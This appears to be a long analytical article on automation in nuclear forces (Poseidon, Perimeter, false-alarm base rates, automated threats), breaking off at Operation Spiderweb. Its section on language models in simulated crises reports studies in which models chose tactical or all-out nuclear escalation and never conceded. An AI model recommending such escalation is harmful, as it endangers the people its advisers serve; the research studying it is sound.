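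Poseidon is also a radiation hazard in peacetime. Its reactor is so small that it probably has little shielding. If a vehicle sinks during a test, the navy would have to recover its reactor from the seabed. The head of Norwegian intelligence told CNN in 2021 that radiological accidents had already happened.

### Why it has to steer itself

Sea water conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A signal falls to 1/e, or 37%, of its strength roughly every 250/√f metres, where f is its frequency in hertz. That distance is 1.8 metres at 20,000 hertz, a typical frequency for messages to submarines, and about 28 metres at 82 hertz, the frequency of a Russian transmitter near Murmansk. A vehicle 1,000 metres deep would be 36 times the longer distance below the surface, where e⁻³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶, of the signal's strength would remain.

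Submarines receive radio messages by raising an antenna above the surface, floating one on the water, or listening at very low frequencies (U.S. Naval Institute, 1988). A Poseidon at full speed and depth could do none of these. It would have to slow down and rise to receive a message, which would make it easier to intercept. Sound carries much further than radio under water, but at 70 knots the noise of the vehicle's machinery and the water rushing past would probably drown out an acoustic signal.

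Poseidon must therefore run its reactor, hold its depth and find its way across an ocean without help. Satellite navigation signals can't reach it, so it presumably relies on inertial instruments, whose errors grow over the voyage as the Snark's did. It may correct these errors with sonar readings of the seabed. Against a port, a two-megaton warhead would make up for an error of a kilometre or so.

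Only Poseidon's steering is automated. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian press report that it might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces on the way to its target, but Sutton expects its route planning to be simple and fairly direct, because simple systems are more reliable. Even if the press report were right, people, not the drone, would still have chosen the target port.

Poseidon's anti-ship role is harder to classify. In July 2018 the Russian defence ministry said that Poseidon would be able to attack aircraft carrier groups as well as coastal sites. A carrier moving at 30 knots covers more than 500 kilometres in ten hours, so target coordinates set at launch would soon be useless. Poseidon would have to receive updates, which exposes it, or find the ships with its own sonar, which works badly at high speed. If its software selected a carrier group without human input, Poseidon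 would be an autonomous weapon like the Harpy, but with a nuclear warhead.

No public evidence shows that Poseidon can do this, including Russia's announcements since 2019. Several analysts doubt that the anti-ship role is real. On present evidence, people would choose the drone's target and order its launch, and onboard guidance would take it there, as with a ballistic missile.

Poseidon differs from a ballistic missile mainly in how long it takes to reach its target. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that at 70 knots it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland, and 57 hours from the Barents Sea. At a quieter 25 knots, the trip from the Barents Sea would take almost a week. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire on the first day, the weapon would still be under way, and Russia might have no way to transmit an order to abort.

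Engineers could reduce this danger by making Poseidon slow down at set times and listen for an order to turn back. Whether they have done so is unknown. A recall link would have the same weaknesses as a drone bomber's, and engineers would likewise have to decide what the vehicle should do if it receives no signal.

### Waiting at sea for an order

Lemmer leaves open whether Poseidon is a single-use torpedo or a vehicle that could roam the oceans for months until it received an order to attack. In October 2026 the Russian military expert Dmitry Boltenkov told Izvestia that it could remain motionless in the ocean and start its mission as soon as a signal arrived.

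Sutton considers Poseidon a torpedo. He argues that a vehicle meant to roam would need thrusters for slow manoeuvres and a buoyancy system, and the leaked drawing appears to show no buoyancy system. He adds that a roaming vehicle with unlimited range would not need a large submarine to carry it, because the navy could launch it from a pier. This argument is weaker, because a torpedo that can cross an ocean could also be launched from a pier, though a submarine, unlike a pier, can hide the weapon until leaders decide to use it.

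There have also been rumours of a version called Skif, which would wait in a container on the seabed and so would not depend on a submarine that an enemy might track and sink. Lemmer mentions a special-purpose ship, the Akademik Aleksandrov, that could place and recover such weapons. No public evidence shows that Russia has deployed Skif.

A stationary weapon would be much easier to contact than one travelling at speed. Its container could receive signals through a cable to the shore or an antenna on a long wire. The government would have no weapon to recall unless someone sent the launch signal. Once launched, the weapon would be as difficult to stop as a Poseidon launched from a submarine.

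Most of the danger would arise while the weapon waited. No crew would be there to notice a fault or guard the warhead, and a rival's deep-sea vehicle might find the weapon and take it away. If the weapon started only on a signal, it could fail if an enemy cut its cable. Setting it to start when signals from home stopped would leave the decision to launch to a machine, which would go further than the Soviet Perimeter system reportedly did. Nobody has shown that Russia plans to do this with Poseidon.

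Poseidon would also count as an uncrewed nuclear platform, like a drone bomber on patrol, if Russian sailors could order a waiting one home or collect it after months at sea. Boltenkov's account of what the weapon could do comes close to this, but he is one expert, and neither Putin nor the defence ministry appears to have described such patrols.

### What the Seabed Treaty and New START covered

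The Seabed Treaty of 1971 restricts Skif more than the submarine-launched version. Its parties, which include Russia, the United States, Britain and China, may not place nuclear weapons on the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast. The ban also covers launching installations and other structures specifically designed to store, test or use such weapons. A Skif container on the floor of the mid-Atlantic would clearly violate the treaty.

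The ban does not apply to a country's own coastal waters. This exception mattered less in 1971, when no torpedo could cross an ocean. A Poseidon with a range of 10,000 kilometres could legally lie on the seabed a few miles off Kamchatka and still reach the American west coast.

The treaty also doesn't cover weapons that float above the seabed. A Poseidon hovering at a depth of 500 metres would be outside its terms, as a missile submarine is. If the vehicle rested on the bottom without a container, its legality would be debatable. When states negotiated the treaty, the United States held that craft able to navigate under water would not violate it by resting on the bottom. But the negotiators had submarines in mind, and that position may not extend to a Poseidon, which is itself a weapon. In any case, other countries would have to detect the weapon before they could allege a violation.

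New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. It counted the warheads on intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles, and counted each heavy bomber as one warhead. Poseidon is none of these, and according to 19FortyFive, an American defence website, treaties such as New START had no provisions to limit it.

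New START's caps did not cover Poseidon, but the treaty included a procedure that could have led to limits on it. If one side believed the other was developing a "new kind" of strategic offensive arm, it could raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission. The two governments could then have agreed to count Poseidon, for example by treating each one as a deployed warhead. Thirty of them would have used about 2% of Russia's allowance. But the procedure only gave the United States a right to discuss Poseidon, and Russian officials maintained that the weapon fell outside the treaty. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and New START expired in February 2026, before Poseidon had entered service. The two countries would need a new agreement to limit it.

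### Burevestnik and Haeil

Russia is developing a similar weapon for the air, Burevestnik, a cruise missile whose nuclear engine gives it what Putin calls "unlimited range". Russia tested it on 21 October 2025, according to Business Day's *Putin keen to show Russia remains a major military power* (2025). The chief of the Russian general staff said that it flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. That is an average of about 930 kilometres an hour, which is consistent with the speed below Mach 1 listed in *On the Horizon* (Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, 2025). Norwegian military intelligence confirmed a launch from the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya, but that does not establish how far the missile flew.

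Burevestnik was not ready for service after its successful test flight. Putin said the armed forces still had to work out how to use the missile and prepare the infrastructure for it, according to the Arms Control Association. In 2024, a satellite-imagery analyst had found a possible launch site next to a warhead store at Vologda. An earlier prototype exploded at a test site on the White Sea in August 2019, killing five scientists.

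Burevestnik would be easier to recall than Poseidon, because radio works in the air. If Russia has given it a suitable link, it could circle for hours during negotiations. But radars and fighters could find it in that time, and a subsonic missile is not especially hard to shoot down once found.

North Korea also claims to have a nuclear-armed underwater drone, the Haeil, whose name means "tsunami". State media first reported a test in March 2023 and said the drone had spent more than 59 hours under water before its test warhead exploded. In April they announced that a second version, the Haeil-2, had covered 1,000 kilometres in about 71 hours. That is an average of 14 kilometres an hour, or less than eight knots. A drone that slow probably runs on batteries, and it could reach South Korean and some Japanese ports but not the United States.

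South Korea's military said the North had probably exaggerated or fabricated its claims. North Korean state media published photographs of a torpedo-shaped vehicle and an explosion at sea. These are evidence that North Korea has built something, but not that it carries a working nuclear warhead or can navigate for three days. State media also say the Haeil can be launched from a port or towed by a surface ship, so North Korea would not have to build special submarines for it. This is a plausible reason for a country with few reliable submarines to want such a weapon.

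### What Poseidon adds to deterrence

Putin presented Poseidon in 2018 as an answer to American missile defences. He argued that without new weapons these defences would eventually make Russia's nuclear arsenal worthless. Interceptors in Alaska and California are meant to hit warheads in space, so a weapon that arrives under water avoids them. Poseidon is also meant to guarantee retaliation. Even if an American attack destroyed most of Russia's missiles and killed its leaders, a Poseidon already at sea could reach an American port days later. Some analysts therefore call it a "third-strike" weapon.

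But Russia can already retaliate with its missiles, since it has more than 1,500 deployed strategic warheads and the United States has only 44 long-range interceptors. James Mattis, then the U.S. defense secretary, said in 2018 that Poseidon would not change the nuclear balance because Russia could already hit American cities. Horowitz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because Poseidon can attack ports but not inland missile silos and command centres. If missile defence stopped Russia's missiles, Poseidon would replace only part of what Russia had lost.

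Poseidon makes more sense as insurance against much better defences. In 2025 President Trump ordered a far larger missile shield, now called Golden Dome, and Russian planners can't be sure it will fail. However, adding warheads and decoys to existing missiles would also make a shield less effective. The analyst Michael Kofman, whom Lemmer quotes, calls improving existing systems "infinitely cheaper". The Insider mentions accusations that one of the programme's main purposes is to siphon off public money, which might explain some of the spending but would be hard to prove.

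The guarantee of retaliation also depends on the submarines that carry Poseidon. Only the Belgorod can launch it today, and a single submarine could be sunk and can't be at sea all the time. Izvestia's experts expect Russia to build more Poseidon submarines for this reason. Russia's ballistic-missile submarines already provide the same kind of guarantee, with weapons that reach inland targets and arrive within about half an hour.

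Horowitz and colleagues see a larger effect at sea. If Russian leaders believed that Poseidon could reliably hit an American carrier group, they might consider using a nuclear weapon against ships in a war that was going badly. Fear of such a strike could make the United States more cautious. It could also lead Washington to promise a nuclear response, which would make escalation more likely. These effects depend on Poseidon having an anti-ship role, which analysts doubt.

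Lemmer suggests that Poseidon may serve to test small reactors for later vehicles. Most underwater drones are slow and cannot operate for long because they run on batteries. A drone with such a reactor could stay on patrol for months. Russia would no longer need a crewed submarine to carry nuclear weapons within range if it armed such a drone with them.

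## Perimeter and the automation of the launch decision

Perimeter, nicknamed Dead Hand, is a command system that the Soviet Union built so that it could retaliate with its missiles even after a nuclear attack had killed its leaders. Perimeter automated part of the launch order, unlike Poseidon, which steers itself after people have ordered its launch. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to take the last step, though according to an early and influential account, they had very little left to decide.

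### How Perimeter worked

No official description of Perimeter is public, so accounts of it rest mainly on interviews with people who worked on it. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* sets out the middle of the process as a series of if-then checks. Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, covers the beginning and the end. Together they give this sequence:

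1. In a crisis, the general staff, the highest body of the Soviet military, switches the system on by sending a coded message to a radio station. The message contains part of the code that unlocks the missiles.
2. Sensors for light, radiation, ground tremors and air pressure look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil.
3. If the sensors detect one, the system checks whether its links to the general staff still work.
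4. If the links work and a set time passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is still alive to order retaliation. The set time was probably between 15 minutes and an hour.
5. If the links are dead, the system immediately gives launch authority to the officers on duty in a protected bunker.
6. The officers launch command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour and broadcast the order to fire.
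7. The nuclear missiles launch on that signal, without any action by their own crews.

Accounts differ on the fourth step. Horowitz and colleagues describe the set time as a countdown that ends with the transfer of authority unless somebody orders the system to halt. According to IEEE Spectrum, the system shuts down if the links are working and a quiet interval passes. If the general staff had survived but was too confused to send any order, it would lose its authority under the countdown but keep it under IEEE Spectrum's version.

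The Soviet Union tested the later steps on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two missiles fired 40 minutes apart in what looked like an ordinary test. Blair reconstructed the test from interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. The general staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow. The station passed the launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, a test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, a large nuclear missile, which left its silo and flew to a test area in Kamchatka.

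Perimeter went on combat duty in 1985, according to West Hawaii Today (2012). The United States also had command rockets from the 1960s until 1991, but they broadcast a recorded message to missile crews, who then had to launch the missiles themselves. Perimeter's rockets sent their signal directly to the missiles, so even if officers in the bunker made the final decision, the system bypassed the missile crews, who might have hesitated or refused.

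### Where a person remained

In Blair's account, people had almost no part in the decision once the general staff had switched the system on. Equipment at the radio station registered the explosions and the loss of contact, composed a launch order, added the unlock codes and transmitted the order. The command rockets then fired automatically. Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present to carry out "certain mechanical procedures".

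In most later accounts, the people in the bunker could decide whether to launch. West Hawaii Today calls the system "partially automatic" in an article about Colonel Valery Yarynich, whose job was to perfect it. Horowitz and colleagues, citing interviews with former Soviet officers, write that a human would have remained in the loop for the final decision. Accounts differ on how many people were in the bunker. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, describes three duty officers, while the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, summarising a 2009 Wired article, mentions a single man with a launch button.

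These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because Blair also describes people in the bunker. If no order could go out without one of his "mechanical procedures", the team could have stopped the launch by refusing to perform it. Blair doesn't say what the procedures were. The 1984 test can't settle the question either, because the launches would have looked the same from outside whether or not somebody had pressed a button.

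Some former Soviet officials said that the military studied a dead hand, and perhaps developed one, but never put it into service. Horowitz and colleagues note that these officials may have meant a fully automatic system. If so, their testimony is consistent with the other accounts, because the Soviet Union could have considered a fully automatic version, rejected it and deployed one that left the last step to officers. This is the most plausible reading, but it rests on what people recalled years later about a secret system.

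The officers' decision would also have been hard to make well. They would have received their authority because they could no longer reach anyone above them, so they could not have asked for confirmation. They would have learned from the machine that nuclear weapons had exploded and that the general staff was silent. An officer could still have refused, but he would have had little evidence of his own to support his decision.

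### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret from the United States. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, it keeps a doomsday machine secret, which defeats the machine's purpose as a deterrent. Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, explained Perimeter's secrecy by saying that the system was meant to restrain Soviet leaders. Zheleznyakov said its purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads", according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, which quotes the Wired article.

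With Perimeter, a leader who received an ambiguous warning could switch the system on and wait, instead of launching his missiles for fear of losing them. If the warning was false, no bombs would explode and the missiles would stay in their silos. If it was real, the country could retaliate even if the attack killed him. Perimeter could have made a mistaken launch less likely, as long as leaders trusted it enough to wait.

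Secrecy was also dangerous, because American planners who did not know about Perimeter might have thought they could paralyse the Soviet arsenal by destroying the command centres in Moscow. Such an attack would have met the two conditions for transferring launch authority to the bunker, by cutting the links to the general staff and setting off nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

The United States dealt with the same problem by giving some commanders advance authority to retaliate. Blair writes that they could do so if nuclear weapons exploded on American soil and contact with the national leadership was lost, conditions much like Perimeter's. Such arrangements existed from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s. They required no special machinery, but they relied on commanders to judge whether the conditions had been met.

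### What is known about Perimeter today

In 1993 Blair wrote that Russia was keeping Perimeter on alert and spending heavily to modernise it. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system existed and was on combat duty. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) says only that the system may still be active in some form.

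Russia has retired the SS-17 missiles whose silos held some of the original command rockets, so a working Perimeter would need newer command rockets. It isn't publicly known how much of the present system is automatic or whether Russia has added modern AI to it. Russian politicians still find it useful to mention Perimeter. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to the Dead Hand in an online quarrel with President Trump, who said the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

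### The false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983 Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on watch at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The centre used Oko satellites to detect the light of missile engines. Shortly after midnight the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. A siren sounded, and a red screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". The system assigned the report its highest confidence level.

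Petrov later said that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50/50 and had a "funny feeling" in his gut. He told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He also said that he expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile engines.

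Petrov could not launch anything himself. His job was to warn his superiors, and Schwartz and Horowitz write that a warning could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation. Retaliation was not certain, because others in the chain of command could also have questioned whether a real attack would involve just five missiles. But they would have had only minutes to consider this, and they would have started from a report that an attack was under way.

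### Why about one alarm in a thousand is real

Even a good warning system produces mostly false alarms if real attacks are rare enough. Suppose a system detects every real attack but also gives one false alarm a year, and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Over a thousand years there will be about a thousand false alarms and one real alarm, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about one in a thousand. Statisticians call the frequency of attacks the base rate, and people often forget it when a reliable machine raises an alarm.

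If there are r real attacks and f false alarms a year, the share of alarms that are real is r/(r + f). The table shows how this share changes under other assumptions.

| False alarms | Real attacks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | One in 1,000 years | 0.1% |
| One in 10 years | One in 1,000 years | 1% |
| One a year | One in 100 years | 1% |
| One in 10 years | One in 100 years | 9% |

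These rates are only illustrative, because nobody knows how often to expect real attacks. No country with an early-warning system has ever suffered a nuclear attack. But the result does not depend much on the exact numbers. Petrov's 50/50 estimate would have been right only if real attacks were as common as false alarms of the same kind.

The base rate of attack also rises in a crisis. If there is a 1% chance of an attack in a particular week and false alarms still come once a year on average, an alarm that week has about a one in three chance of being real. It deserves to be taken much more seriously than usual, although it is still more likely to be false. Leaders would also be most tempted to switch on an automatic system during a crisis.

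A second, independent source of evidence makes it much easier to tell real attacks from false alarms. Suppose ground radars confirm every real attack but only one false satellite alarm in 10,000. In a thousand years there would be one confirmed real attack and 0.1 confirmed false alarms, so about 91% of confirmed alarms would be real. The lack of radar confirmation in Petrov's case was therefore strong evidence that the alarm was false, provided the radars could already have detected any missiles.

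Perimeter had a similar safeguard, because it required evidence of explosions. Sunlight on clouds can look like a missile launch, but it can't shake the ground or raise the air pressure. However, a single event could set off several of the sensors at once. If a warhead exploded by accident at a Soviet base during a crisis and the blast cut the communication lines, the sensors would correctly detect the explosion and the system would give the bunker launch authority, although nobody had attacked.

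The same arithmetic limits how much a human in the loop can help. With one false alarm a year, a system that launched on every alarm would start a war within about a year. If an officer checked each alarm before launch and believed only one false alarm in a hundred, he would still be fooled about once a century, ten times as often as a real attack occurs in this example.

### Automation bias in nuclear warning

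Officers may be fooled more often than that if they trust the machine too much. According to Horowitz and colleagues, Army researchers wrote that Patriot operators had in effect ceded control to the machine at the time of the 2003 shootdowns. A nuclear warning officer has even less chance to learn when to distrust his equipment, because he will never see it detect a real attack.

The wording on a warning screen can make automation bias worse. The satellites Petrov was monitoring had detected a flash of light, but his screen displayed a missile strike warning. Horowitz and colleagues argue that automation bias would have been less likely if the screen had shown only "flash", because Petrov would have known what the system had detected. But he would then have had only minutes to interpret the flash himself.

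Automation can also mislead a government over months. During the Cold War the KGB developed a computer program called VRYAN that compared Soviet and American strength and was meant to indicate when Soviet leaders needed to strike first. Intelligence officers tended to send data that matched the leadership's existing fears, which the program's output then appeared to confirm. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and Horowitz and colleagues suggest this may have made them more inclined to believe a numerical result.

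Modern machine learning would not solve this problem. A program learns to recognise something from examples, and there are no examples of preparations for a nuclear surprise attack. At best, it could report that an opponent's forces were behaving unusually, which might mean that they were preparing to attack or to respond to an attack they feared.

American officials worry most about a false alarm, while Chinese officials worry more that their warning systems will miss a real attack, according to research that Horowitz and colleagues cite. A more sensitive system misses fewer attacks but usually produces more false alarms.

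Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who once led the Pentagon's AI centre, is more concerned about AI outside the nuclear system (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, 2025). He saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control. But armed forces already use AI in intelligence analysis and conventional operations, and its output can reach nuclear decision-makers who don't know where it came from. Shanahan wants the government to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. This rule would be fairly easy to introduce but hard to enforce once a summary had passed through several offices.

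### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther, who had argued for a nuclear-armed drone ten years earlier, and Curtis McGiffin proposed on the website War on the Rocks that the United States build its own dead hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the argument, hypersonic missiles, stealthy nuclear cruise missiles and underwater nuclear drones leave less time to respond to an attack. The attacker might destroy the American command system before the president could give an order, or rush him into a bad one. An automated system would help to guarantee retaliation, so an enemy would have less reason to attack.

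The argument starts from a real weakness in US command. The United States has hundreds of missiles and several submarines at sea, but only one president and a few command centres, so an enemy might hope to stop retaliation by attacking the people who would order it.

It isn't clear, however, that automation is the right remedy. A system meant to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive has to act on early warning, the source of Petrov's false alarm. If the aim is only to retaliate afterwards, the system can wait for explosions, as Perimeter did, but then there is no great need for speed. American submarines could wait hours or days for an order from a surviving leader. The United States also has aircraft that can take over command of its missiles, with people aboard to confirm the order.

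Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, oppose automated launch even though their research suggests that it could make threats more effective. They cite the risk of hacking and malfunction, and give the example of the faulty flight-control software behind the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They recommend that nuclear states strengthen their second-strike forces instead, which would address the fear behind the 2019 proposal without giving a machine the power to launch.

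Shanahan said in September 2019, a few weeks after the proposal appeared, that nuclear command and control was the one area in which he would hesitate to use AI. In his 2025 article, which does not discuss Lowther and McGiffin, he argues that the launch decision must stay with people because machines lack common sense, an understanding of context and moral judgement. The claim about common sense may weaken as AI improves, but the shortage of data would remain, because even a much more capable system could not be tested against a real nuclear attack before a government relied on it.

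A simple rule applied to several good sensors might lead to fewer mistakes than people make, as supporters of a dead hand could argue. But a state would have to show that the combined system of sensors, software and communications was safer than the people it replaced, and this is very hard to measure because real attacks are rare.

### Automated threats in a crisis over Estonia

A government might also automate its weapons to win a confrontation that it had started. Political scientists often compare a nuclear crisis to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, because his opponent knows that he can no longer swerve. A threat against a nuclear-armed country is hard to make credible, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would carry it out regardless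 of the consequences, unless its designers had programmed it to account for them.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this idea with three survey experiments in Britain. Respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against targets in Britain or elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his troops in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, he announces that AI will launch a nuclear weapon automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the threat is genuine.

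In the first survey, in September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one version. Compared with those who read that Putin would decide, those who read about the automatic system thought Russia was 12.3 percentage points more likely to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line. They were also less willing to cross it, and 20% strongly opposed doing so, compared with 10.9% of the other group. Reading about the automatic system also raised estimates of the chance of an accidental Russian launch by more than 13 percentage points.

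The wording may have made these effects larger, because respondents to the automated version read that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that statement for a second survey of about 1,060 people in February 2024. Respondents still found the automated threat more credible, but the effect on their willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant. In their August summary, Schwartz and Horowitz say automation made the public just over 13 points more likely to expect a nuclear launch. They describe a sample of more than 1,000, so the figure probably comes from the second survey.

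In an October 2024 survey, 117 Members of Parliament read both versions in random order. Support for crossing the line was about nine percentage points lower, or roughly ten of the 117 MPs, when the threat was automated. But the MPs put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack at about 39% in both versions and did not consider an accident significantly more likely with the automatic system.

The two samples therefore support the theory in different ways. Automation made the threat more credible to the public but did not reliably make them back down. MPs became more willing to back down, although they did not find the automated threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about what a computer would do, even though their best guess was the same, or may have thought they could more easily justify retreating to voters by citing an unprecedented automated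 threat.

Neither explanation has been tested. The MPs' result also comes from a small sample, and because the MPs saw both versions, they may have noticed the difference more than they would in a crisis. The findings are some evidence that automation could help a government coerce an opponent, but they don't show that it would help much. Even in the first survey's automated version, more than 40% of respondents supported crossing Putin's line.

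The public's fear of accidents is reasonable given the trigger in the scenario. Strike aircraft routinely take off for patrols and exercises, and warning systems can mistake harmless objects for missiles. An automatic system triggered by takeoffs or missile warnings would probably have far more chances to make a mistake than one that required nuclear explosions, as Perimeter did.

### How to prove that a launch is automatic

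The experiment leaves out one of the hardest parts of making such a threat, which is convincing the opponent that the automatic system is on. Respondents were told that two intelligence agencies had confirmed this. A real government would find it harder to establish, because software is not easy to show. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to that of a driver in a game of chicken who tears out the steering wheel but can't throw it out of the window, so the other driver can't see that he has given up control.

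The government could let foreign inspectors examine the code, but the inspectors might find a weakness that would let them disable the system. They also could not be sure that the code they saw was the code in use, or that the system had no hidden off switch. A test launch would prove little, for the same reason that the 1984 test leaves the role of Perimeter's officers unclear.

A government could also falsely claim to have an automatic system. If opponents back down from automated threats, it would get the benefit without the danger. Opponents know this, so they have reason to doubt an honest claim too. Schwartz and Horowitz think public statements would be somewhat believable because a leader caught bluffing would lose credibility. They also think a claim would be more believable from a leader who was losing a war or known to distrust his own officers. In some cases, spies or intercepted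 messages might show whether the claim was true.

A threat of automatic retaliation can work without complete proof, since even a modest chance that it is real might make an opponent hesitate. But a government that automated its launch decision and failed to convince anyone would give up the ability to stop a launch, while its opponent still acted as though a person could be persuaded to back down.

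Schwartz and Horowitz suggest a binding agreement against automated launch, which would go further than the existing political pledges of human control. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, and possibly impossible, to verify. Inspectors would face much the same difficulty as a government trying to prove that its system was automatic.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

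Perimeter followed fixed rules. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can instead assess a description of a crisis and recommend a response. Two studies from 2026 tested these recommendations and produced results that at first look very different.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and the opponent was not told.

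| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne counted tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. This figure may be too high, because he included every action at or above a certain level of escalation, and threats of strategic attack rank above the use of tactical weapons. In one game, Claude described such a threat as staying below actual nuclear use. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level that the simulated accident raised.

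GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadlines were part of different scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight American and Chinese models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, 76 of which involved escalation in a crisis. The researchers varied the country being advised and some of the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times. In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, or they could recommend threatening or using conventional or nuclear force.

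The share of answers about escalation that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and the Claude model in this study never did.

Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so the gap between them can't be due only to the choice of models. Part of it comes from what each study counted. A game in Payne's study lasted almost 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 choices. If each choice had a 1.9% chance of being nuclear use, the highest rate in the benchmark, about 45% of games would include at least one use. At 8%, the benchmark's lowest rate for threats and use combined, about 92% of games would include at least one threat or use. The choices in a game aren't independent,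 but the calculation shows that a model that rarely chooses a nuclear option in any one answer can still choose one in most long games.

The design of the games probably explains much of the rest. Payne's models played characters, some of them meant to be unpredictable, and in at least one scenario a player was told that the opportunity might not come again. Every game had a winner. These features may have encouraged the models to treat nuclear weapons as a way to win. No people played the same games, so it is unclear whether human players would have been more restrained.

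### Why these simulations don't predict a real system

In the benchmark, the average share of nuclear answers across models was 31% when the model advised North Korea and about 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in the two countries' strategies. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike increased the share by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, but had no significant effect on most of the other models.

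The models also often gave different answers to the same escalation prompt. All five answers matched in only 43% of cases, and in 24% they included both nuclear and non-nuclear options. Jensen and colleagues used a setting that allows some randomness, and a different setting might have made the answers more consistent. They also warn that a consistent model is not necessarily a restrained one, since Gemini was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

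Unlike the benchmark, an armed force would give a model its own instructions, intelligence reports and software tools, and test the complete system. Its officers could ask follow-up questions or reject the advice. The benchmark offered only fixed options, so a model could not propose private talks or ask for more information. It also had no expert answers for comparison. A rate of 8% or 23% is therefore not the chance that a military system would recommend a nuclear threat, and still less the chance that a government would make one.

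The studies are more useful as a warning to anyone who wants to use such models as advisers. An officer who asked a model once in a crisis might receive a confident recommendation to threaten nuclear use, and never learn that the same model would have recommended something else if he had asked again. Asking several times would reveal the disagreement, but the officer might not know to do so, or even know that a model had written the assessment.

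## Operation Spiderweb: conventional drones against nuclear bombers

On 1 June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's security service, the SBU, attacked Russian bomber bases with small drones launched from trucks. Each drone carried about three kilograms of conventional explosive, but most of the aircraft they destroyed were bombers that could carry nuclear weapons. The operation is the clearest case so far of cheap conventional drones destroying part of a country's nuclear forces.

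The SBU smuggled the drones into Russia and packed them into wooden containers whose roofs opened by remote control. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) describes 18 months of planning and five target bases, from the Arctic to the Amur region near China. Russian drivers, apparently unaware of their cargo, parked the trucks near the bases. One truck stopped about seven kilometres from Belaya, a base in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. According to National Security Journal, Ukraine probably used the Osa, a quadcopter that can fly at 150 kilometres an hour. At that speed, the drones would have reached Belaya in less than three minutes.

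President Zelensky said that Ukraine used 117 drones and as many operators, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Destroyed Russian bombers seen in first satellite images after Ukrainian drone strike*. The drones meant for Ukrainka, in the far east, exploded on the way, which may be why CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare* puts the number of target bases at four.

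### Aircraft claimed and aircraft confirmed

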